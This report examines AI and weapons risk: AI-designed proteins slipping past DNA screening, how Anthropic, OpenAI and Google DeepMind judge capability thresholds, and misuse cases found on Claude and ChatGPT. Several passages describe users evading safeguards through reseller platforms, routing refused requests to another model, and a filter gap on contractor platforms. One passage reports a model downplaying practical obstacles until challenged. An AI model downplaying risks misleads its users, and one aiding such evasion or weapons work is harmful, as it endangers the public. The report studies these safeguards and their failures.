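Someone with a protein design still needs DNA to make it, which scientists usually order from specialist companies. Many of these companies voluntarily check orders against known dangerous sequences. This works well for copies of known toxin genes. But a design tool can suggest a protein with a different sequence that might still do the same thing, and developers did not necessarily design the screening software to detect such proteins.

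Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, worked with four DNA synthesis companies to find out how serious this gap was. They used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, and the screening systems did not consistently catch them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Microsoft, whose researchers led the project, says thousands went undetected.

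The team then helped the software's makers improve it. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the sequences that the researchers considered most dangerous, as Donlon reported for the engineering site GlobalSpec. The 3% they missed is a share of those sequences only, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 75,000 designs would get through.

It is also unclear how many of the missed sequences would produce working toxins, because a protein that a computer predicts will stay harmful may do nothing in reality. The original gap may therefore have been less dangerous than the thousands of missed sequences suggest, and we don't know whether the remaining 3% contains many working toxins or none.

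The screening software did improve, and quickly once somebody had looked for the problem, but two limits remain. An update doesn't affect orders placed with a company that doesn't screen. This is one reason Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, commenting on the phage study in *Science*, called for legally required screening, as Xinhua reported. The software also still depends on resemblance to something known, so it can't look up a newly invented protein that has no natural original. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which of these proteins would be dangerous is a significant future challenge.

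The phage designs are close to natural genomes, which is somewhat reassuring. Good screening software would probably flag an order for a dangerous virus that resembled a natural one as closely. Screening becomes less reliable as the designs become more original.

### From a design to a weapon

A design on a computer is a prediction that something will work. In the phage study, about 94% of the designs the researchers built did not produce a working phage, even though they had already discarded the less promising candidates.

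This failure rate gives less protection against someone who can test many designs. At the rate in the phage study, a person who could build and test a single design would have a 5.6% chance of success. A laboratory that could test 50 would have about a 94% chance of at least one success, if we treat the designs as independent. The failure rate is therefore a serious obstacle for an amateur, but for a well-equipped team it mostly adds expense. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a similar point about research in general. AI designs often fail, but testing them is so much faster than designing by hand that the tools can still speed up the work.

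Phages are also unusually easy to test, because the researchers could see whether bacteria died. A designer has no comparable test for whether a new virus would spread between people, and so would have to rely much more on predictions. The National Academies found that biological models have limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. A toxic protein is simpler to design than a virus, but it doesn't reproduce, so an attacker would have to make and deliver enough of it to hurt people.

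Someone with a design that works in the laboratory would still have to complete most of the steps needed to cause harm. None of the studies above compared specialists who had a design tool with specialists who did not, so we can't tell from them how much the tools improve anyone's chances of carrying out an attack.

A trial that counted only successes could also miss the main danger from these tools, because a design might make a skilled group's weapon more harmful without making it more likely to work.

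## How developers decide whether a model is dangerous

Before each release, a developer uses test scores, trial results and expert opinions to decide who may use the new model and under what restrictions. The largest developers have promised to strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. With each release, they publish a system card describing the model's safety tests. Anthropic explains its judgements on chemical and biological weapons at unusual length, so this section follows its September 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 from start to finish.

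### From threat model to judgement

Anthropic starts from two threat models. In the first, CB-1, people with basic technical training use a model to make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. In the second, CB-2, a well-resourced team uses one to develop a novel weapon. People have made known weapons before, so a novice mostly lacks skill, while a team working on something new needs ideas and judgement that few people have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines the CB-2 threshold as the ability to do the work of the rare specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

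Anthropic thinks a catastrophe with a novel weapon is highly unlikely, because someone would have to try to make the weapon, succeed and then use it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists the company's estimates from August 2026: a 1–10% chance that a given actor makes the attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used, deliberately or by accident. Mowshowitz thinks the last estimate is far too low. Multiplying the three gives each actor somewhere between 5 chances in a million and 2 in 1,000. That range is too wide to show whether a slightly better model makes the risk unacceptable. The decision about a particular model depends much more on tests of what it can do.

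Mythos 5.1 exceeded most of the thresholds Anthropic had set for known weapons. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where models have long outperformed the typical expert. On another test, of designs that might evade DNA companies' screening, the model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

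In the card's summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", but in the detailed discussion it writes that this is difficult to say with full confidence and that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold". The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the automated tests measure the model's knowledge but not what a beginner could do with it.

The judgement on novel weapons depends mostly on expert opinion. Anthropic asked specialists to red-team the model, which means testing it by playing an adversary, and to rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers insights only a world-leading expert could. The biologists' median rating was 2. Of the three chemists, two put the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert and one gave it 0. Nobody has yet given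 any model a 4.

The specialists judged most of the attack scenarios they had developed with the model to be feasible. Scientists on fellowships at Anthropic tried to design a novel or enhanced agent, but their plans were rated only marginally feasible. The model tended to tell people that practical obstacles were unimportant until they challenged it, and some of its figures were guesses. People who didn't know what to challenge carried these errors into their plans, while experts caught more of them. If this holds generally, the model is most useful to people who already have expertise.

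One exercise gives some support to the opposite conclusion on CB-2. The consultancy Frontier Design Group paired each of five biologists with an LLM expert and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, and the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. But graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. That is uncomfortably close to what the CB-2 threshold describes, though there were only five teams, the plans existed only on paper, and the specialists were not necessarily world leaders.

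Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold because the model produced few novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only experts would catch. Anthropic still restricted the model's help with dual-use biology.

It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the model's system card. In a similar 16-hour exercise, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold but asks what result would have put it above. The question is reasonable, because a model could save a team more and more time without ever replacing a world-leading specialist.

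### The safeguards that follow

Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate automated filters that check exchanges as they happen and block some of them. They also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns that a single exchange might not reveal, and can close the accounts of people who seem to be planning harm. They can limit the most sensitive abilities to vetted users. Outside testers still find failures in these safeguards, so Anthropic pays people to report them and has a process for fixing them quickly.

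Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how the company uses the threshold to choose a model's safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 had the stricter set, called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level), which includes filters, vetting of exempt users and measures against theft of the model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the outside checks. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had only ASL-2, which relies mainly on refusal training and channels for reporting problems. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, Anthropic has committed to at least ASL-3 for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

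Since June 2026 Anthropic has also released its strongest models in two forms, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos, which has looser filters. The capability tests apply to both, but the risk from each depends on its filters and users.

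A low risk rating is also only as reliable as the company's knowledge of its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover the platforms on which contractors rate Claude's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access. Vendors had vetted them, so the gap was less dangerous than if it had been open to the public. Still, when Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, one of the main safeguards behind that rating had been missing from these platforms for nine months. By September, Anthropic called the risk low.

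### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic first applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It had ruled out serious help to novices from earlier models, but after the planning trial it decided that it could not do so for Opus 4.

OpenAI reasoned similarly. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. In July the company treated its new ChatGPT agent as having reached that level, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

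Concluding that a model gives serious help requires much stronger evidence than concluding that serious help cannot be ruled out. The second conclusion is about the limits of the evidence rather than about the model. People easily confuse the two because both lead to the same safeguards.

Adding safeguards can make sense even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model gives novices serious help. Safeguards that would prevent the resulting harm are worth having if that harm would be more than five times as bad as the burden of the safeguards. A weapon that might kill thousands of people easily meets this condition. The decision to add safeguards therefore shows that the developer considered the chance too high to ignore, but it is only weak evidence that the chance was 90% rather than 20%.

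### What had changed by 2026

By 2026, Anthropic's main uncertainty had shifted from whether its models could help novices make known weapons to whether they could help experts develop novel ones. Its judgements on the second question changed quickly.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors |
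| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Below the threshold |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Below the threshold, but "a much less clear judgment" |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Below the threshold, with some uncertainty |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the threshold |

In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Four months earlier, it had judged that its best model could not help such actors with novel weapons.

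The threshold changed during the same period. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions from April, describes CB-2 as the ability to significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, obtain and deploy weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By September, the definition required the model to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 nearly meets the April definition, depending on how destructive the weapons would be, but falls short of the September one.

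Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only one route to a novel weapon. It would not cover, for instance, a team that already had its experts and used a model to work several times faster. In Anthropic's defence, the old phrase "significantly help" is vague, and a model good enough for CB-1 would probably help almost any biologist a little. Anthropic had already noted in April that CB-2 "would be meaningless if it were synonymous with CB-1". The new definition is clearer but harder for a model to meet, and Anthropic should expect suspicion for changing the threshold as its models approach it.

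The outlet gentic.news argues that developers are biased in how they handle such uncertainty, because they tend to reach a verdict of "not crossed" when measurements are poor. In 2025, Anthropic did act as if a model had crossed the CB-1 threshold because it was uncertain. A year later, it was uncertain about CB-2 and recorded the model as below the threshold. The practical difference may be small, since Anthropic tightened its restrictions on biology both times, but a developer can loosen a voluntary restriction more easily than one it has promised to keep.

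### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's two thresholds are similar to Anthropic's. A model reaches High if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical in biology.

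In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, its top risk threshold. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model widely. A model that crosses even the top threshold can therefore still be released, as long as the company has safeguards that it judges to be sufficient.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called critical capability levels. The one for weapons covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It concerns help to people with low to medium resources, so it is closer to CB-1 than to CB-2. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The model was not necessarily safer than Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, both released earlier, because Google may have required stronger evidence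 before treating a threshold as crossed.

Google has since added "tracked" levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the newest version. This resembles the remedy that gentic.news proposes for the bias towards "not crossed". An intermediate level lets a developer respond to weak evidence without overstating it, though the developer still has to decide when a model has reached that level.

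### Open-weight releases

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model, and nobody can recall an open-weight release if a serious danger emerges later. Developers should arguably require stronger evidence of safety before releasing a model's weights than before offering a model they can still restrict.

For an open-weight model, the most relevant test is what it can do after someone deliberately modifies it. OpenAI tried this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in harmful biology, and concluded that even this version was below its High threshold and only slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. Makers of other open-weight models have generally published much less about weapons tests. Reflection has announced laboratory trials but no results, and the detailed public tests of Kimi K3's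 capabilities in targeting and drone software came from Anthropic, a competitor of its developer.

Developers often defend open releases by comparing them with existing models, as OpenAI did, but small increases compound over successive releases. If each release helped an attacker 10% more than the best one before it, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the help would grow 2.6-fold after ten releases.

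Government testing institutes have begun to examine open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with malicious requests far more often than leading American models. That difference matters for casual misuse but much less for a determined user, who could remove the refusals from any open-weight model. The UK's AISI found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that open-weight models were perhaps four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that also held for biology, open-weight models would have caught up with Claude Opus 4 by early 2026, and the safeguards Anthropic added in May 2025 would have delayed misuse of such capabilities by less than a year.

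### Who checks the developers

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself and then decided what the results meant, so the conflict of interest in company-run trials also applies to the final judgement of whether the model is dangerous.

METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, with access to some unpublished material, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion of very low risk. That part concerned automated research, so the criticism doesn't directly apply to weapons, but it shows that outside reviewers can find the argument for a confident rating inadequate. Since April, Anthropic has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of these reports. According to Mowshowitz, the trust did not request one for the August report.

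Developers can reply that they know their models best and that they publish unflattering findings. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, but now credits the company with disclosing alarming information it could have withheld, such as the missing contractor filters. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although readers can't tell what a company has chosen to leave out.

Much of the evidence is also unpublished, partly for good security reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the most important tests. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the CB-2 decision depended mostly on human-run exercises, in which the model had shown poor judgement and few original ideas. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. Outsiders can rerun an automated test if the developer shares it, but they can't easily recreate a panel of specialists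 or check how generously the specialists scored the model.

Government institutes could fill part of this gap, because their staff can see classified information and don't profit from a release. AISI and CAISI have tested models before release under agreements with developers. They depend on companies for much of their access and don't publish everything they find. Some laws now require developers to assess severe risks, but companies still do most of the testing.

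### The cost to legitimate science

Strict safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. The company argued that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so a filter based on intent will miss some of them.

Even an accurate filter can block mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, and that a filter catches 99% of those questions but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 questions, it would almost certainly stop the one harmful question, along with about 1,000 legitimate ones.

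*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% in August. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits, so people studying how to prevent epidemics or treat poisoning are still among those most likely to run into the filters.

Vetted access is meant to solve this by checking who the user is instead of guessing their intent from the question. For example, a life scientist whom Anthropic approves can use Mythos with looser restrictions. This should work well for an established laboratory, but it may work less well for a student, a small company or a researcher in a country where the developer can't easily verify credentials. An approved user could also still misuse the model.

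## Weapons work that companies have found on their own systems

Once people are using a model, the company that runs it can look at their requests for signs of who is trying to misuse it and for what, which tests before release can't show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes activity that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Much of it was hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda, but it also included five cases of biological research and six involving conventional weapons.

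### How a company finds misuse

In one of the biology cases, in May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. A blocked request isn't necessarily suspicious, since the filters also stop many legitimate scientists. But when Anthropic reviewed this one, it noticed that the work was due to take place at a military research institute, although the application suggested that the researchers were civilians.

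Investigators then examined the account behind the request and others connected with it. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Many of the scientists were virologists, some with military links. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. Anthropic also shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

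In a broader search for misuse, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Anthropic describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and only some as having notable dual-use potential, though McPhillips reported all 35 as potentially concerning in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

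An AI company can see a real missile team working on its own projects with its own equipment for weeks or months. No experiment can produce this kind of evidence, because volunteers in a trial do what the researchers ask, and nobody can recruit a real missile team and randomly assign half of it to work without AI.

An AI company can also see weapons projects on its systems early, before any hardware has been built. In the past, most of what the public learned about secret weapons work came from governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators, who pieced it together from recovered hardware and public records.

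In its report, Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of people's work. It has no control group to show how the same people would have managed without the model, so any such judgement is an analyst's estimate from reading the conversations.

### Five biological research projects

The people in the biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

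| Subject | Who the users appeared to be | How far the work got | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Virologists on an unauthorised platform, with work planned at a military institute | Beyond the funding proposal, judging from later research documents | Nothing on the blocked application, but later some editing of research documents |
| Bird flu | A researcher at a credible institution | Early planning, though the group probably had virus samples | Clerical help with study design, data analysis and writing |
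| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | A customer of an account reseller, applying for a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | The whole draft, in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A database and a system for designing new molecules | Help with building both |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Several design projects on a computer | Help with the designs and with progress reports |

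Anthropic banned the accounts, but its filters stopped only part of this work, though much of the news coverage described the company as having blocked it. The filters blocked the original chikungunya application. They also confined the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, but the researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic thinks these models added little and that a stronger one would have helped much more. This is plausible, though the company is judging its own safeguards.

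The filters let the other three projects through. They allowed the orthopoxvirus application because its stated focus was weakening the virus, and the venom and toxin projects went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were specialists working on new molecules that might become medicines. Filters that blocked them would also block a lot of drug research.

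The orthopoxvirus case is the clearest example of a capable model doing substantial scientific work. Claude Opus 5 wrote the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. The document took an hour, when a scientist might have needed weeks, but it was only a proposal. A laboratory with high-containment facilities and live viruses would presumably have written some proposal anyway, so the model probably saved time rather than making the research possible.

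### The argument over intent

Anthropic argues that people who openly state harmful aims are often unsophisticated, while a serious weapons programme would look like ordinary science. Its example is Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

This history is a good reason not to accept an innocent explanation at face value, but it also makes the suspicion nearly impossible to disprove, because an innocent laboratory and a well-disguised one would have much the same conversations with Claude. These cases therefore give readers little reason to change their minds about how many such laboratories serve weapons programmes.

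Anthropic doesn't serve the scientists' countries, so even a harmless researcher there would have to get around its restrictions to use Claude. The scientists' efforts to conceal their locations may therefore be less incriminating than they look. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes an anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity who thinks the scientists could be legitimate researchers who want the same help as their American and European colleagues.

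Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but that scientists also want the best tools for their careers. He said that all the pathogens in the report are current threats to public health, and that the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases. He would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding, and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme before judging whether a project belonged to one. Anthropic withheld the names, so outsiders can't look up any of this.

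The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports for the national programme. A scientist might do this to protect unpublished results, but it is a better reason for suspicion than a hidden location because it is harder to explain by the regional restrictions.

Other experts were far more alarmed. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a *New York Times* article by Volz, quotes two former US officials who had read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors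 are covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

Weber's description goes beyond the published evidence. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing it. Anthropic concludes that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls to do significant dual-use work, but it does not see the cases as evidence that Claude is making a biological threat imminent. Koblentz's more cautious reading seems right, although Weber and Monarez may have relied on knowledge of weapons programmes that they couldn't share.

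### Weapons software

Intent is much clearer in the conventional weapons cases, since a ballistic missile has no medical use. Four of the six groups used Claude to design weapons or write weapons software. These groups already had expertise and access to hardware, so they differed greatly from the novices in most of the trials.

A group in northern Yemen went as far as a live test. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz and McPhillips both infer that it is the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. Members ran several copies of the model at once and gave each a job, such as writing or reviewing code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of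 their requests, but not all.

The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since within hours members asked Claude to help them find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

We can learn little about the quality of Claude's contribution from one failed test, since rockets can fail for many reasons unrelated to software. It is more informative that the group, which had come to depend on the model for engineering work, returned to it quickly and could start looking for the fault the same day. If trained engineers are scarce in northern Yemen, this help could be valuable, but there is no similar group without AI for comparison.

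A small team in Russia, probably freelancers according to Anthropic, wrote software for a swarm of explosive drones. They intended the drones to select targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards.

Designing a system is much easier than getting it to work. In the simulated drone tests that Anthropic published alongside this report, even the best model's drones missed on most launches. The Russian team had human engineers and its own equipment, so it might have done better, but its ambitions don't show that it had a usable weapon.

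Two of the cases came from China. In one, a user whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer was working on a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude helped write a specification, parts of the software and a proposal of more than 200 pages intended for the Chinese navy. The user repeatedly asked Claude to criticise the proposal as a hostile expert would, then used the criticism to improve the next draft.

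The other Chinese user, whom Anthropic considers a military-industrial researcher, built a set of about 16 programs for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences. The programs ranked an opponent's sites by value and vulnerability. The user took them through 12 versions and, partway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software worked, although a military would still need accurate data and a good deal of testing before relying on it.

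In all four cases, Claude seems to have supplied skilled labour more than secret knowledge. It wrote and tested code, and drafted and criticised documents. Even experts in a state programme have limited time, and a model that does part of their work lets them finish sooner or attempt more.

Benchmarks and trials with novices are poor measures of how much a model helps a competent weapons team. Testers would need to measure how much time the model saves the team. The graders' estimates of working days in the Claude Mythos 5.2 exercise come closer to that.

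### Buying goods and studying foreign weapons

The remaining two groups did not use Claude to build anything. A person who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used it to find suppliers and write purchasing documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. The person openly wrote in briefings to a director that the aim was to get round European trade controls. At least one order had apparently shipped. Anthropic could not confirm that every customer belonged to the Russian government or defence industry, and one of the five strands of work was a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit.

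This case suggests that a model can help people obtain materials, at least with the paperwork, although this is one of the steps on which AI is supposed to help least. Claude did much of the time-consuming work of searching for suppliers and writing to them in three languages. Anthropic notes that such misuse is especially hard to detect because each request looks mundane.

In the other case, a user in China who claimed to lead a three-person intelligence team asked Claude to study foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers. The work relied on public information and included a 23-page report on another country's programmes. The user intended the briefings for senior Chinese leaders. The purpose was partly to develop countermeasures, so the research might eventually have affected weapons design. Still, governments everywhere study each other's weapons, and this is the least alarming of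 the six cases.

Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to each group and, in some cases, shared information with outside partners. It has also introduced new filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

Outsiders have to trust Anthropic about who these people were, because its conclusions rest on account data and private conversations that it can't publish in full. Users also have many reasons to lie. The torpedo designer, for example, posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector. The Russian drone team claimed funding from three Russian state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this. It concluded that the team was not a state entity, partly because eight of the nine accounts it found had done only ordinary freelance work.

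### Questions about poisons and biological weapons on ChatGPT

Anthropic believes it was the first private company to publish evidence of its own platform's potential misuse for biological weapons. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have released comparable case studies since. The main account of such misuse on ChatGPT is a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which drew on current and former AI company employees, policy advisers and weapons researchers.

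Pearl (2026) summarises the investigation for the technology site Gizmodo in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Some instructions were reportedly simple enough for a high school student to follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

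OpenAI replied that most of the questions were about poisons. It told the newspaper that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said it refers users to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger.

ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, so these hundreds of people were roughly one user in a million. Some of them may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the safeguards. But the true number could be much higher, because the figure includes only people whose questions came to OpenAI's attention.

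The number of dangerous exchanges is also unclear, because the experts judged only some of the answers accurate. Pearl doubts that the answers added much and suggests that reliable books are probably more dangerous for now. Novices did poorly in the Active Site trial, which supports some scepticism about the biological questions, but that trial did not test poisons. A poisoning would usually threaten far fewer people than an epidemic but could still kill someone.

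The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* draws on the same investigation and adds detail about what happened inside OpenAI. The company flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. It lowered that rating in the autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because this would block health researchers.

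The employees' findings don't necessarily contradict the lower rating, because bad answers show that safeguards failed, and the rating is supposed to reflect what the model could do without safeguards. But a company that lowers a model's rating has less reason to keep its safeguards strict, so evidence that the safeguards were already failing should have made OpenAI more cautious about lowering the rating.

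No US law required OpenAI to report the users. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian news report, mentions a bill that Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in May to make AI companies report evidence of dangerous threats. It is difficult to decide which users to report. If, hypothetically, 5 out of 500 were serious, reporting them all would expose 495 harmless people to a police inquiry, but the five could continue with another chatbot if the company reported nobody.

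### Why the cases can't be turned into a rate

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they do not represent typical misuse. The cases can therefore show that state-linked specialists use Claude for weapons work, but not how many do.

Even if companies published every case they detected, the total number of weapons projects would remain unknown. If a company finds 20 in a year, there were 40 if it catches half of them and 400 if it catches one in twenty. The company doesn't know which is closer, because it can't count the projects it missed. A rise in the number of cases would be just as hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic's new weapons filters should help it find more projects even if the true number stays the same.

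The detected cases are also probably unrepresentative. Careless users are easier to catch than careful ones, and a company will find more of whatever it searches for. Anthropic's 30-day search covered institutions it already associated with adversarial states, so it could not have found a similar project at a laboratory in a friendly country.

None of the weapons or biology cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic filters Fable more strictly and vets Mythos users, which may have kept out people who would misuse them. But Fable had been available for less than three months when the report's coverage ended, so there was little time for anyone to misuse it or for Anthropic to notice. It is also less reassuring for weapons software than for biology that the strongest models weren't involved, because Opus 5 beat both Mythos models at drone strikes in Anthropic's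 simulations.

A ban ends only the activity that the company can see. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. The Chinese researcher who targeted Taiwan was running another model on an internal network. The developer of the virologists' platform arranged for a competitor's more permissive model to receive the requests that Claude would refuse. As Gounder points out, Anthropic doesn't say which model that was or whether it answered. A project that moves to an open-weight model disappears from every company's records, so to a company it looks the same as one that has stopped.

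It isn't always clear which model people meant to use. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. McPhillips reports that one user with suspected links to the Chinese military was using Claude for surveillance work but thought it was Kimi. The presence of a military user on Claude therefore doesn't prove that the person preferred it. This doesn't undermine the virologists' case, because their platform was built to reach American models.

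Anthropic also had its own interests in publishing. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that the report came out two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. A report about catching weapons developers makes the company look vigilant. The report's main recommendation for biology, giving verified users access to the strongest abilities, is also what Anthropic already does with Mythos. But the report contains plenty that is embarrassing. A company interested only in publicity would probably have left out that Claude wrote much of the code for sending refused questions elsewhere.

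John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are in an uncomfortable position when they have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. In the biology cases, for example, Anthropic had to decide whether a foreign scientist's research was too dangerous to assist. It had less information than Koblentz would want and no one outside the company to appeal to.

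Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but stressed that both were voluntary. He said in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. With publication optional, the public learned about the ChatGPT exchanges about a year later, after people inside the industry had spoken to a newspaper.

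## Violent attacks in which a chatbot was consulted

Since January 2025, police searching attackers' phones and online accounts have repeatedly found conversations with a chatbot. The attackers used guns, knives and explosives, which are much easier to obtain than the CBRN weapons that most AI testing concerns. The laboratory obstacles that stop novices therefore offer little protection against such attacks.

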